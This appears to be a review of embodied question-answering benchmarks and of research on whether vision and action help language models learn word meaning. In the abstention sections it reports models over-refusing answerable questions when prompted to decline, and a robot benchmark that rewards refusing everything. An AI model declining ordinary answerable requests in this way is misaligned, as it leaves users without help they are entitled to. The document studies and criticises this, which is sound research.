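*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) defended the navigating agents by arguing that they at least reached the right place, which the question-only model could do only by chance. But an agent that reaches a car can still guess its colour. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) also found that the agents' navigation depended little on the question. An agent that never received the question ended up 4.11 metres from the target on average, and one that did ended up 4.17 metres away.

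Thomason and colleagues then removed navigation from the problem by giving each model the evidence from a correct search. On the EQA data, a model with images and the question scored 64.0%, one with only the question 48.8%, and one with only the images 44.2%. They also tested IQUAD V1, which randomizes room contents so that the same question has different answers in different rooms. A question-only model scored 41.7%, no better than chance, while the full model scored 88.3%. The full model received a map of the objects' true positions instead of images, so the result shows that the answers depend on the room, but it doesn't show that a model can see well enough to answer the questions.

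Later data sets have reduced guessing without eliminating it. On OpenEQA, a leading 2026 model still scores 38.9% without exploring.

### An audit of 800 questions

In November 2026, Garg and colleagues published a test of whether an agent's right answers rest on what it saw. It has 200 episodes in simulated houses. Each episode has a target, such as a sink, and a recorded correct route to it, which passes through anywhere from one room to four or more. A program used the simulator's log of what the camera could see to write 800 multiple-choice questions about things along these routes, such as which room held the kettle. Each question therefore comes with a list of the frames that should support its answer.

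Garg and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the evidence. They used one model throughout, Qwen3-VL-4B:

| What the model receives | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 33.0% |
| The answer options only | 39.0% |
| The question, the options and the name of the target's room | 45.4% |
| The question, the options and images from its own exploration | 45.5% |
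| The question, the options and images from a replay of the correct route | 57.4% |

Chance accuracy is 33.0% because 175 questions have two options, 245 have three and 380 have four, and (175/2 + 245/3 + 380/4) ÷ 800 = 0.330.

The exploring model did not reach the target in any of the 200 episodes. It chose a valid action at every step but travelled only about one metre on average. In 172 episodes, the simulator stopped it after eight steps in a row that did not change its position. This failure could not be seen from the model's accuracy, which was the same as without any images.

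The overall scores were nearly tied because the model did better with images on some questions and worse on others, and these differences roughly cancelled out. When asked whether an object had been in view and then disappeared, the model scored 61.8% with its own images and 36.3% without any. When asked which room an object was in, it scored 46.3% with images and 65.0% without. The comparison is slightly unfair to the exploring model, because only the version without images received the name of the target's room when answering.

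The design also penalizes exploration, because the right answers describe a recorded route that the exploring agent did not follow. If that route passes through four rooms and the agent enters one, "one" is an accurate answer to how many rooms the robot entered, but it counts as wrong. Garg and colleagues kept such questions because the score shows what a user of the whole system would get, but an agent that explored well by another route could still lose marks.

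### Three flaws in the questions

Garg and colleagues also checked their own questions and found three faults.

The model could often answer without any evidence. It scored high without images on four of the eight question types, which make up 397 of the 800 questions. On questions about which of two objects the robot saw first, it scored 60.3% when given only the answer options.

Some questions came with the wrong evidence. To show that a bed had been in view and then disappeared, the program cited the first and last frames in which the bed was visible, but no later frame without it. A model that relies on these frames will answer that the bed never disappeared. The replay score on this question type was 39.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing "yes" or "no" at random.

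For questions about how many rooms the robot had entered, the program often cited one image per room, so the number of images equalled the number of rooms in 69 of 116 questions. A rule that counts the images without looking at them would score 59.5%. The model scored 68.1% with the replayed images, so it may have been counting images, recognizing rooms or doing some of both.

These faults do not explain the whole advantage of the correct route. Without the two types with faulty or revealing evidence, the model would score about 59% with the replay and 45% with its own exploration, judging by the scores for each type. But even with the replay, it got more than 40% of the questions wrong, perhaps partly because the simulator logged objects as small as 33 pixels.

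### Why leading models gain so much more

Exploring raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 0.1 points in the audit and Gemini 4 Argon's score on OpenEQA from 38.9% to 84.5%. The results are compatible because the agents and the questions are very different.

Garg and colleagues' main model has 4 billion parameters and takes images of 256 by 256 pixels. It chooses each movement from the current view alone, with no record of its earlier actions, so it can keep turning back and forth. The rule for stopping a stuck agent also counts turns on the spot, so it can end an episode while the agent is still looking around. Each condition ran only once.

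Yang and colleagues measured how much this kind of weakness matters by having models search virtual worlds for glitches. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model brought 40.0% of the glitches into view, less than half of Gemini 4 Argon's share. In the larger worlds, where no glitch was visible from the starting point, the small model exposed only 23.7%. Training on examples of good searches raised this to 67.5%, so small models can learn to search. But the trained model was still much worse at recognizing what it had found. It correctly reported 19.0% of the glitches it had exposed, while Gemini 4 Argon reported 61.3% of its own.

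The type of question matters too. OpenEQA's questions are about the place, so an agent can answer what colour the sofa is after any route that shows it. Many of the audit's questions are about events on one particular route, which an agent can't learn about if it barely leaves its starting point.

The audit is therefore good evidence that an agent can score well on accuracy even when it completely fails to explore, but not that agents in general ignore what they see. The gain on OpenEQA is an average, so it does not show which answers came from the pictures.

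### Scoring the evidence along with the answer

One way to check individual answers is to mark the observation as well. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Destination*, did this in EXPRESS-Bench, a set of 2,044 questions about scanned buildings. A VLM gives each answer a mark σ for correctness, from 1 to 5 as in OpenEQA. It also gives a grounding mark δ, based on the last image that the agent saw. The mark is 1 if the image is relevant and the answer describes it accurately, 0.5 if the image is relevant but the answer describes it wrongly, and 0 if the image is irrelevant. The score for N questions is

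C = (1/N) Σᵢ (σᵢ × δᵢ)/5 × 100%

Suppose there is one carton of milk on the counter:

| Last image | Answer | σ | δ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The counter with the carton | "Yes, one carton" | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| The counter with the carton | "No" | 1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| A bedroom | "Yes, one carton" | 5 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that moved at random scored 62.8% when Jiang and colleagues counted only correctness, and 37.0% when they included the grounding mark. Their system, Fine-EQA, fell from 64.0% to 40.6%. Language models that received only the question scored 57–59% for correctness, so the best exploring agent was only about five points ahead of guessing from the question. People who watched the correct route scored 84.0%.

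The guessing scores are higher than they would be on OpenEQA's scale, because this formula gives a completely wrong answer 20% instead of 0%. GPT-4's 59.0% from the questions alone would be about 49% on that scale.

The grounding mark is also imperfect. It counts only the last image, so an agent that saw the milk, turned round and then answered would get a δ of 0. One image may be too little to support a "no", which can take several views of the counter. An agent can also guess while facing the right object, so a high δ shows that the evidence was available but doesn't show that the agent used it.

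*JRDB-AVR* (Cai, Ke and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to point to its evidence. It uses recordings from a robot with an all-round camera in crowded places. Its 2,098 questions are mostly about people, such as what someone did before joining a group. The agent asks for a view by giving a time and an angle. It must return its answer with a time and a box around the right person, and it gets full credit only if both the answer and the evidence are correct.

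Cai and colleagues tested small open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The best of the standard methods answered 33.7% of the questions correctly, but none got both the answer and the evidence right more than 6.0% of the time. Their own agent, which records what it has seen in a graph, answered 38.5% correctly and got both right 14.5% of the time. Removing the graph hardly changed its accuracy (37.7%) but cut the combined score to 9.2%, a drop that would not have shown up in a test of answers alone. They call a right answer without correct evidence a hallucination, which is too strong, because a model may have looked at the right person and drawn a poor box, a common error in small models.

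A simpler check is whether the answer came before the evidence. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) describes a test, without a moving agent, in which a model receives a scene in stages over a conversation. The models were right 40.1% of the time, but only 28.7% after the researchers removed answers given before the supporting part of the scene had arrived. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell from 83.0% to 58.8%. The same check would work for an exploring agent that settled on an answer about the kitchen before reaching it.

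### When the agent should decline

An agent that has not seen the evidence should say so. If someone asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, a robot that has never been in the bathroom could cause a fall by answering "dry".

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, found that such questions are common. They showed 50 people videos of homes and collected 500 questions for a robot, of which 32.4% had no reliable answer in the video. They then built AbstainEQA, which pairs OpenEQA's 1,636 questions with 1,636 unanswerable ones written by annotators. The table shows the five types, with the share that the best model and people declined to answer:

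| Why the agent should decline | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits several things | "What is on the white cabinet?", with several white cabinets in view | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| The question assumes something false | What the teddy bear on the bed is made of, when there is no bear | 39.7% | 94.2% |
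| The agent would have to touch something | What is inside a closed box | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The recording lacks the information | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| All types | | 42.8% | 91.2% |

The other models declined less often overall. GPT-4o declined 32.1% of the unanswerable questions, GPT-5 22.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.0%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

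*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* uses strict scoring, described in its supplement. A hedged guess such as "most likely red" counts as a failure to decline, and so does an estimate that a ceiling is about 8 to 9 feet high, which many people would find useful. But people faced the same rule and declined more than twice as often as the best model, so strict scoring doesn't explain the gap. Some questions are also unanswerable only because the agent can't act. A robot with an arm could open a closed box, and one that can talk could ask which cabinet the person means.

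Ambiguous questions also affect how an agent explores. When Wu and colleagues replaced clear questions with unanswerable versions about the same objects, an agent reached the target 61.4% of the time instead of 77.2%, and it processed an average of 51 images instead of 36. Part of this drop in success is unavoidable, since an agent asked about "the pillow" cannot know which of several pillows the researchers chose as the target.

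### Cautious in words only

Telling a model that it may decline to answer makes it decline more often, including when it shouldn't. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B this instruction, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 28.6% to 75.9%. Its precision, the share of its refusals that were correct, fell from 76.9% to 56.8%, which implies that the share of answerable questions it declined rose from about 9% to about 58%. A detailed list of reasons to decline made one exploring agent refuse practically everything. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B declined fewer of the unanswerable questions, 21.7% instead of 31.3%.

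Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at deciding whether to answer from 59.6% to 86.5%, but a version trained without any images also reached 86.5%, and a simple classifier based on word counts reached 85.9%. The annotators' unanswerable questions used different words from the answerable ones ("who", for example), and the models had learned those words. When asked what the painting on the wall showed, the fine-tuned model asked which painting, both in a room with three paintings and in a room with one. The test was designed to measure caution, but it has much the same fault as the one Anand and colleagues found in 2018.

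Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, extended the question to instructions for robots, such as moving "the wooden block" when there are several. Across 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for robots, declined 16.5%. On average, the six models declined only 2.6% of the instructions whose description fitted several objects, and 41.3% of those whose object was missing.

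On a sample of 1,000 instructions, adding a warning and some examples to the prompt raised Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's score from 18.2% to 93.6%. This is weak evidence of better judgement. The correct response to every instruction in the test is to decline, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The test also counts a plan to search for the missing object as a failure, though searching is often sensible for a robot that can move.

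### Controls for a claim of grounded answering

To claim that an agent's answers rest on what it saw, researchers need several controls, some of which Garg and colleagues recommend for their own test:

- Run the same model without images but with the same hints, and train a text-only model on the questions to find patterns in their wording.
- Report how often the agent got the evidence into view, next to its accuracy over all the questions.
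- Give the same model the correct views, with the same number of images for every question, then repeat the test with blank or unrelated images.
- Make the agent identify the view that supports its answer, and accept a view from any point on its route.
- Change the relevant fact, for example by moving the milk, and check that the answer changes.
- Mix answerable and unanswerable questions with the same wording, and report needless refusals as well as wrong answers.

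## What a viewpoint and action add to word learning

An exploring agent can walk around a counter to check whether there is milk on it. Whether moving and acting also help a system learn what "milk" means is a separate question, part of an older dispute about whether a system could learn meaning from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

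### The dispute over text alone

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Understanding an expression means working out that intention. Intentions concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open, so a system that only predicts text has no data from which to learn the relation, however much text it gets.

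In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place, which works for small talk. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", but it couldn't build the catapult, because it has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with an object. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give her useful advice.

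In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model learns from English text and, separately, from a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. A tester then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that this seems unfair, but they use it to show that the task is impossible only because the training data don't connect words to pictures. They accept that a model can learn some meaning when its data include a link to something outside the text. Their argument therefore doesn't cover VLMs, which learn from pictures with captions.

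Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe a formal version of the argument by Merrill and colleagues. A learner can use the statements in a text to imitate an understanding of meaning if each expression always has the same value. If the value depends on context, there may be no algorithm for doing this. Much of what people say to a robot depends on context, since "the mug next to the kettle" refers to a different mug in every kitchen.

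Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine", which refers to nothing. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered every possible stamp, such as one made of clear glass or one that exists only online. Piantadosi and Hill favour conceptual role theory, in which the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mostly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

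Text contains evidence of these relations because people's concepts produced it, much as the moon's movements are evidence of gravity. On this account, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like but may know a lot else about coconuts. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, but they think that agency and an environment like ours may lead to the most human-like understanding.

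Piantadosi and Hill's evidence includes a text-trained model that recovered much of the layout of colour space, meaning which colours are close to which. In related work, language models needed only a few examples to match their colour words with actual colours. For Piantadosi and Hill, this suggests that the models had already learned the right relations between colours. Bender and Koller could answer that the examples supplied what the text had lacked.

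Another reply, which *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes to Mandelkern and Linzen, is that models inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. This kind of reference is of little help to a robot, however. Xie and Alanwar recount Hilary Putnam's example of a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech but still refers to elms by the word "elm", because other people can tell the trees apart. If asked to fetch an elm branch, this speaker could bring back a beech branch.

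In 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues took a third position, that shared experience of the world makes utterances meaningful. Bender and Koller credit them with developing the idea that a learner picks up more aspects of meaning as it gets more kinds of information besides text.

The positions lead to different expectations about experiments:

- If Bender and Koller are right, a text-only model will fail to match words with objects however much text it reads, and data that pair the two can remedy this.
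- If Bisk and colleagues are right, each further kind of experience, such as seeing, acting or dealing with people, should add something that the previous kinds did not.
- If Piantadosi and Hill are right, text-only models should share much of people's knowledge of how words relate, even words about the senses, and pictures should improve it gradually.

Pictures should help under all three positions, so finding that they do cannot settle the dispute. Testing whether a system's response changes with the scene doesn't settle it either, because a text-only model receives no scene. Experiments can show how much each kind of experience adds, and whether acting adds anything that pictures don't.

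### What having a body provides

Embodiment gives a learner at least three things that a collection of captioned photographs doesn't.

Having a body can help an agent learn words in three ways. First, the agent has a first-person view, which shifts as it moves. A mug within reach of a robot's right arm then appears in roughly the same part of the image in every kitchen. Second, the agent can control what it sees. If the mug's handle is hidden, the robot can walk round the table to look for it. Third, the agent sees the consequences of its actions. A robot that tips the mug sees the water run out, which is evidence about what "pour" and "empty" mean.

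A learner can have one of these without the others. The network that learned words from a child's head-camera recordings had a first-person view but controlled nothing. Someone watching a cookery programme sees the consequences of actions, but from a camera operator's viewpoint and without choosing what happens. Most artificial agents have all three, so comparing an agent with a model trained on photographs doesn't show which one caused a difference in their results.

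### A view that moves with the agent

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, compared different worlds while keeping the agent and its instructions as similar as they could. The agent, like DeepMind's earlier ones, learns from reward to follow short written instructions. They tested it on new combinations of familiar words. In a simulated 3D room, for example, it learned to lift every object in a set and to put about 20 of them on a bed or a tray. When told to put one of the other objects on the bed, it succeeded more than 90% of the time, though it had only lifted that object in training.

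They then built a flat version of the task on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent sees the whole grid from above, including itself. It moves one square at a time, picks up an object by stepping onto it, and puts it on the bed by walking there. For this comparison, the researchers used ten objects in each world. The agent practised lifting all ten but putting only three on the bed, and was then tested on putting the other seven there.

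The table gives the results, along with those of a simpler task in which the agent has to find an object by a combination of colour and shape that is new to it, such as a red ball.

| Task | Learner | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting | Grid, fixed view from above | 99% | 40% |
| Putting | Grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| Putting | 3D room | 99% | 63% |
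| Colour and shape | Grid, fixed view from above | 99% | 91% |
| Colour and shape | 3D room | 98% | 97% |
| Colour and shape, left or right | Classifier with one still image | 95% | 80% |
| Colour and shape, left or right | Agent moving in a 3D room | 100% | 100% |

On the putting task, the 3D room beat the grid by 23 points, and centring the grid's view on the agent removed most of that lead. In the centred view, the agent sees only the five by five squares around it, and the picture scrolls as it moves. If a mug is two squares to the agent's left, that arrangement can appear in 63 places in the fixed view, and the network has to learn that they all call for the same movement. In the centred view, the agent and the mug are always in the same part of the picture.

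Centring the view also hid part of the grid, which might have helped by forcing the agent to remember what it had seen. To check this, Hill and colleagues tested a centred window large enough to show the whole grid. The agent scored 64%, so the gain didn't depend on hiding part of the grid.

All of these agents chose their own movements and saw the results, so this comparison is the best evidence that a view tied to the learner's position helps in itself. The benefit came from keeping the agent in one place in the image rather than from showing the world at eye level, since the centred grid still shows the world from above and results in the 3D room were hardly better.

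The evidence is thin because each figure is the average of only five training runs, which varied a good deal. The statistics Hill and colleagues report give a 95% confidence interval of almost nothing to about 40 points for the gain from centring the view, and about 8 to 38 points for the gain from using the 3D room instead of the fixed grid. They acknowledge that the room's six-point lead on colour and shape could easily be due to chance.

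### Moving around or seeing more pictures

The last two rows of the table compare an agent that moves with a classifier that doesn't. The classifier receives the first image of an episode and an instruction such as "find a red ball", and answers "left" or "right". The agent starts from the same image and has to walk to the correct object. Their networks are identical except for the final layer. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent made no mistakes, while the classifier was wrong one time in five.

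Hill and colleagues interpret the agent's richer experience as an implicit form of data augmentation, which means enlarging a training set with altered copies of its pictures. An agent that takes 20 steps to reach a ball sees it from 20 distances and angles under one instruction, while the classifier sees it once. If this is right, the benefit comes from the variety of views, and control is a convenient way to get that variety. A developer might then do as well by photographing each object from many angles.

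The experiment can't test that idea, because no learner received the moving agent's pictures without choosing them. Training a passive network on recordings of the agent's episodes would separate the effect of choosing views from the effect of seeing varied ones. The two learners also differ in how they are trained, since the classifier learns from correct answers and the agent from reward. The classifier also sees the objects only from a distance, which may be why it made mistakes even on its training instructions.

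Another of their experiments shows how much the amount of training data matters. The agent had to obey instructions such as "find [something that is] not a box" in a room with a box and one other object. After it had practised negation with some objects, Hill and colleagues tested it on eight others whose names it knew but had never met in a negated instruction:

| Objects used to practise negation | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the other objects |
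|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With two objects in the room, guessing would give 50%, so the agent that had practised with six objects went to the object it should have avoided more often than not. The researchers suspect it had learned that "not a book" meant any of the other five practice objects, a rule that always works in training but doesn't help with a new word. An agent that practised with 100 objects, with the same viewpoint and control, came closer to a general understanding of "not". This gain of 38 points is larger than any from a change of view.

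Hill and colleagues also tested whether words taught the agent to treat colour and shape separately. They rewarded the agent for collecting only one of two kinds of object on the grid, and either named that kind in advance or left the agent to find out by trying. In episodes where the first pick was right, the agent without words eventually did about as well on new combinations as the agent with them. This suggests, though not conclusively, that an agent can learn to separate colour from shape by acting and attach words to them later.

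### Learning verbs from before and after

A single picture can show what "mug" refers to, but "fill" refers to a change, such as an empty mug becoming full. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicting such changes helps a network learn words. Linguists distinguish result verbs, such as "fill", "open" and "slice", which describe what has changed, from manner verbs, such as "stir", "wipe" and "shake", which describe how someone moves. Ma and colleagues expected prediction to help most with result verbs.

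Each training example has a picture from before an action, a sentence that describes the action, and a picture from after it. The network reads them in one of several orders and learns to predict what comes next:

| Sequence | What comes first | What the network predicts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | Before picture, after picture | The sentence |
| Forward simulation | Before picture, sentence | The after picture |
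| Backward simulation | After picture, sentence | The before picture |

The network learns to predict the next word, and its loss is the surprisal of the correct word. It also predicts a vector for each small patch of a picture, using a contrastive loss like CLIP's. The visual part of the network had already learned from pictures alone, but it started with no knowledge of language.

Ma and colleagues used two sets of examples. One has about 351,000 examples from videos of people doing things such as cooking and assembling toys, and the other has about 489,000 made from photographs. For each photograph, a language model proposed several actions and an image generator drew the result of each. In the test, the network saw the pictures from before and after the action, and the researchers measured the surprisal of the verb and the nouns in the sentence, in bits. A surprisal one bit lower means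 that the network gave the right word twice the probability.

These are the results on the generated pictures after 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. The second column covers only verb-object pairs missing from training, such as "slice" with "banana". The last two columns give the change in how many steps the network needed to learn each kind of verb, compared with captioning alone.

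| Training mix | Surprisal of verbs in new pairs | Manner verbs, all pairs | Result verbs, all pairs | Steps to learn manner verbs | Steps to learn result verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | 8.53 | 8.14 | 8.84 | | |
| Half captioning, half forward | 8.41 | 7.99 | 8.72 | 5% more | 19% fewer |
| Half captioning, half backward | 8.15 | 7.68 | 8.41 | 2% more | 29% fewer |
| Half captioning, a quarter each way | 8.05 | 7.56 | 8.21 | 5% fewer | 28% fewer |
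| A third of each | 8.61 | 8.29 | 8.79 | no change | 15% more |

The best mix raised the average probability of the right verb in new pairs from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 265. Every mix had the same number of training steps, so the networks that simulated had half as much captioning practice and still learned verbs better. The benefit disappeared when captioning made up only a third of the training. Ma and colleagues conclude that predicting outcomes helps only when the network also gets enough practice describing changes in words.

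Backward simulation helped more than forward simulation. The suggested reason is that a network can often predict the after picture fairly well by copying the before picture, but to recover the earlier state it has to represent what the action changed.

The advantage for result verbs is clear in learning speed but weaker elsewhere. By the end of training on generated pictures, the best mix had lowered surprisal by nearly the same amount for result verbs (0.63 bits) and manner verbs (0.58 bits). On real videos the gap was wider, at 0.28 bits for result verbs and 0.15 for manner verbs. The speed measure also needs care because it records when each learning curve has covered a given share of its own total drop, so networks that end at different levels have different thresholds.

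The claim that simulation helps verbs more than nouns is also based mainly on learning speed. With backward simulation, verbs reached the halfway point of their learning curve after about 340 steps instead of 500, while nouns reached theirs at most about 50 steps sooner. In final scores on real videos, nouns improved about as much as verbs. In a version of the experiment where only the last part of each sequence counted towards the loss, nouns in new pairs gained 0.50 bits and verbs gained 0.25.

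To test whether simulation helped only by giving the network more practice with pictures, Ma and colleagues trained additional networks on simulation sequences in which they had swapped the sentences among examples that shared a before picture. These networks saw the same pictures, but the sentences no longer matched the outcomes. The researchers measured how much the surprisal of a word rose when they replaced the after picture with the outcome of a different action. The networks trained on matching sentences were more sensitive to the outcome in every comparison, for both kinds of verb. This is good evidence that simulation helped by linking actions to their outcomes.

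The experiment tests only one of the three parts of embodiment, seeing what actions change. The network sees changes that someone else caused and never chooses an action. Two still pictures also can't show how a person stirs, so manner verbs are at more of a disadvantage than they would be with video. In the generated examples, an image model drew each outcome from a written instruction, so the network may partly have learned patterns specific to that model. The real videos don't have this problem, and they also showed gains, though smaller ones in bits.

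Acting doesn't guarantee that an agent learns how words relate to outcomes. Robots fine-tuned on a narrow set of demonstrations see the results of their movements and can still ignore the noun in an instruction.

### What photographs add to written knowledge

Researchers have also compared models trained only on text with models trained on images too, asking both about the senses and the body without showing them any images. These comparisons can show whether training on images improves the knowledge a model can express in words. They can't show whether the model could find a particular mug, and they involve neither a first-person view nor action.

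Text alone carries a good deal of sensory information. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small network to predict, from word vectors learned from text, how strongly people associate each word with six senses and five parts of the body. The human ratings cover about 40,000 English words. The average squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average rating, so the vectors accounted for a little over 40% of the variation. Errors were lowest for taste and smell and highest for sight and hearing, though the low errors for taste may partly reflect that few words have much to do with it.

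People born blind provide a human parallel to text-only models, although they also have touch and hearing. Their knowledge of what animals look like agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions but differs on colour, according to Xie and Alanwar.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which learned from text, and GPT-4, which also learned from images, to rate 4,442 words on the same scales as people. The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published a later version of the study in 2025. These are some of the rank correlations with human ratings from the 2023 version, where 1 would mean that the model ranked the words exactly as people did:

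| Rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median of 7 scales) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median of 11 scales) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easily a word brings an image to mind | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How strongly people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How strongly people experience it through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both matched people less well on the senses and movement than on emotion. GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to sight, with a correlation of 0.77 between a scale's relation to sight and the size of the improvement. We would expect this pattern if images had helped, but the comparison can't establish that they did. Xu and colleagues point out that OpenAI has disclosed little about how the two models differ, and GPT-4 probably also had more training text and more parameters. GPT-3.5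 also had some of its lowest scores on the visual scales, which left more room to improve there.

Language models also differ from people in the properties they list for abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two cognitive science experiments in which people list the properties of concepts, and gave the same task to 21 language models. The differences for abstract concepts were large and consistent.

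Comparing an image-trained model with the text model it was built from is a better-controlled test. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, using 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether the elbows are higher than the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back. People scored 86%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%.

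| Text-only model | Score | Image-trained model built on it | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9% | 1.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that image training brings no clear advantage. All four gains are positive, so a small benefit is more likely than none, but any benefit is much smaller than the gap between the models and people. Their second task tested whether a model's vector for a sensory word, such as "small", was closer to the vector for a synonym ("little") than to the vector for an opposite ("big"). The image-trained models did no better overall, and BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest.

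Many of the questions require spatial reasoning that captioned photographs rarely teach, such as working out which way the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation. The result provides little evidence about video or acting. A model can also improve on the test without new sensory experience. Fine-tuning on some of the questions raised GPT-4o mini's score from 58% to 79%. On questions about the attributes of colours it scored 100%, compared with 66% for humans, so it had probably learned how the question writers think about colour.

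Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, report a much larger benefit. They compared two of Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 models with the Llama 3.2 vision models built on them, using seven sets of written questions on topics such as school science, everyday physics and social situations. The smaller vision model scored 77.5%, compared with 68.0% for its text-only counterpart, and the larger one scored 85.5%, compared with 78.8%. The researchers also measured how concrete each question was, using human ratings of words in which "apple" scores high and "justice" low. The vision models' lead was widest on the most concrete questions.

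The pattern fits the idea that pictures help most with words for things people can see, but the lead is suspiciously large. The vision models gained 7 to 10 points on general questions, while those in the other study gained 2 to 3 points on questions specifically about the senses. If pictures were responsible, we would expect the larger gain on the questions about the senses. Roy and colleagues list word frequency and the use of a single model family as limitations, but any further training the vision models received could also have caused the lead.

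When Meta released the vision models in 2024, it said that it had not updated the language model's parameters while training the parts that handle images. If this holds for the versions that Roy and colleagues tested, the two models in each pair should answer written questions almost identically, and the difference must come from something other than training on images, such as how each version was tuned to follow instructions. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same text for the same number of steps, pairing the text with matching pictures for one copy and shuffled pictures for the other.
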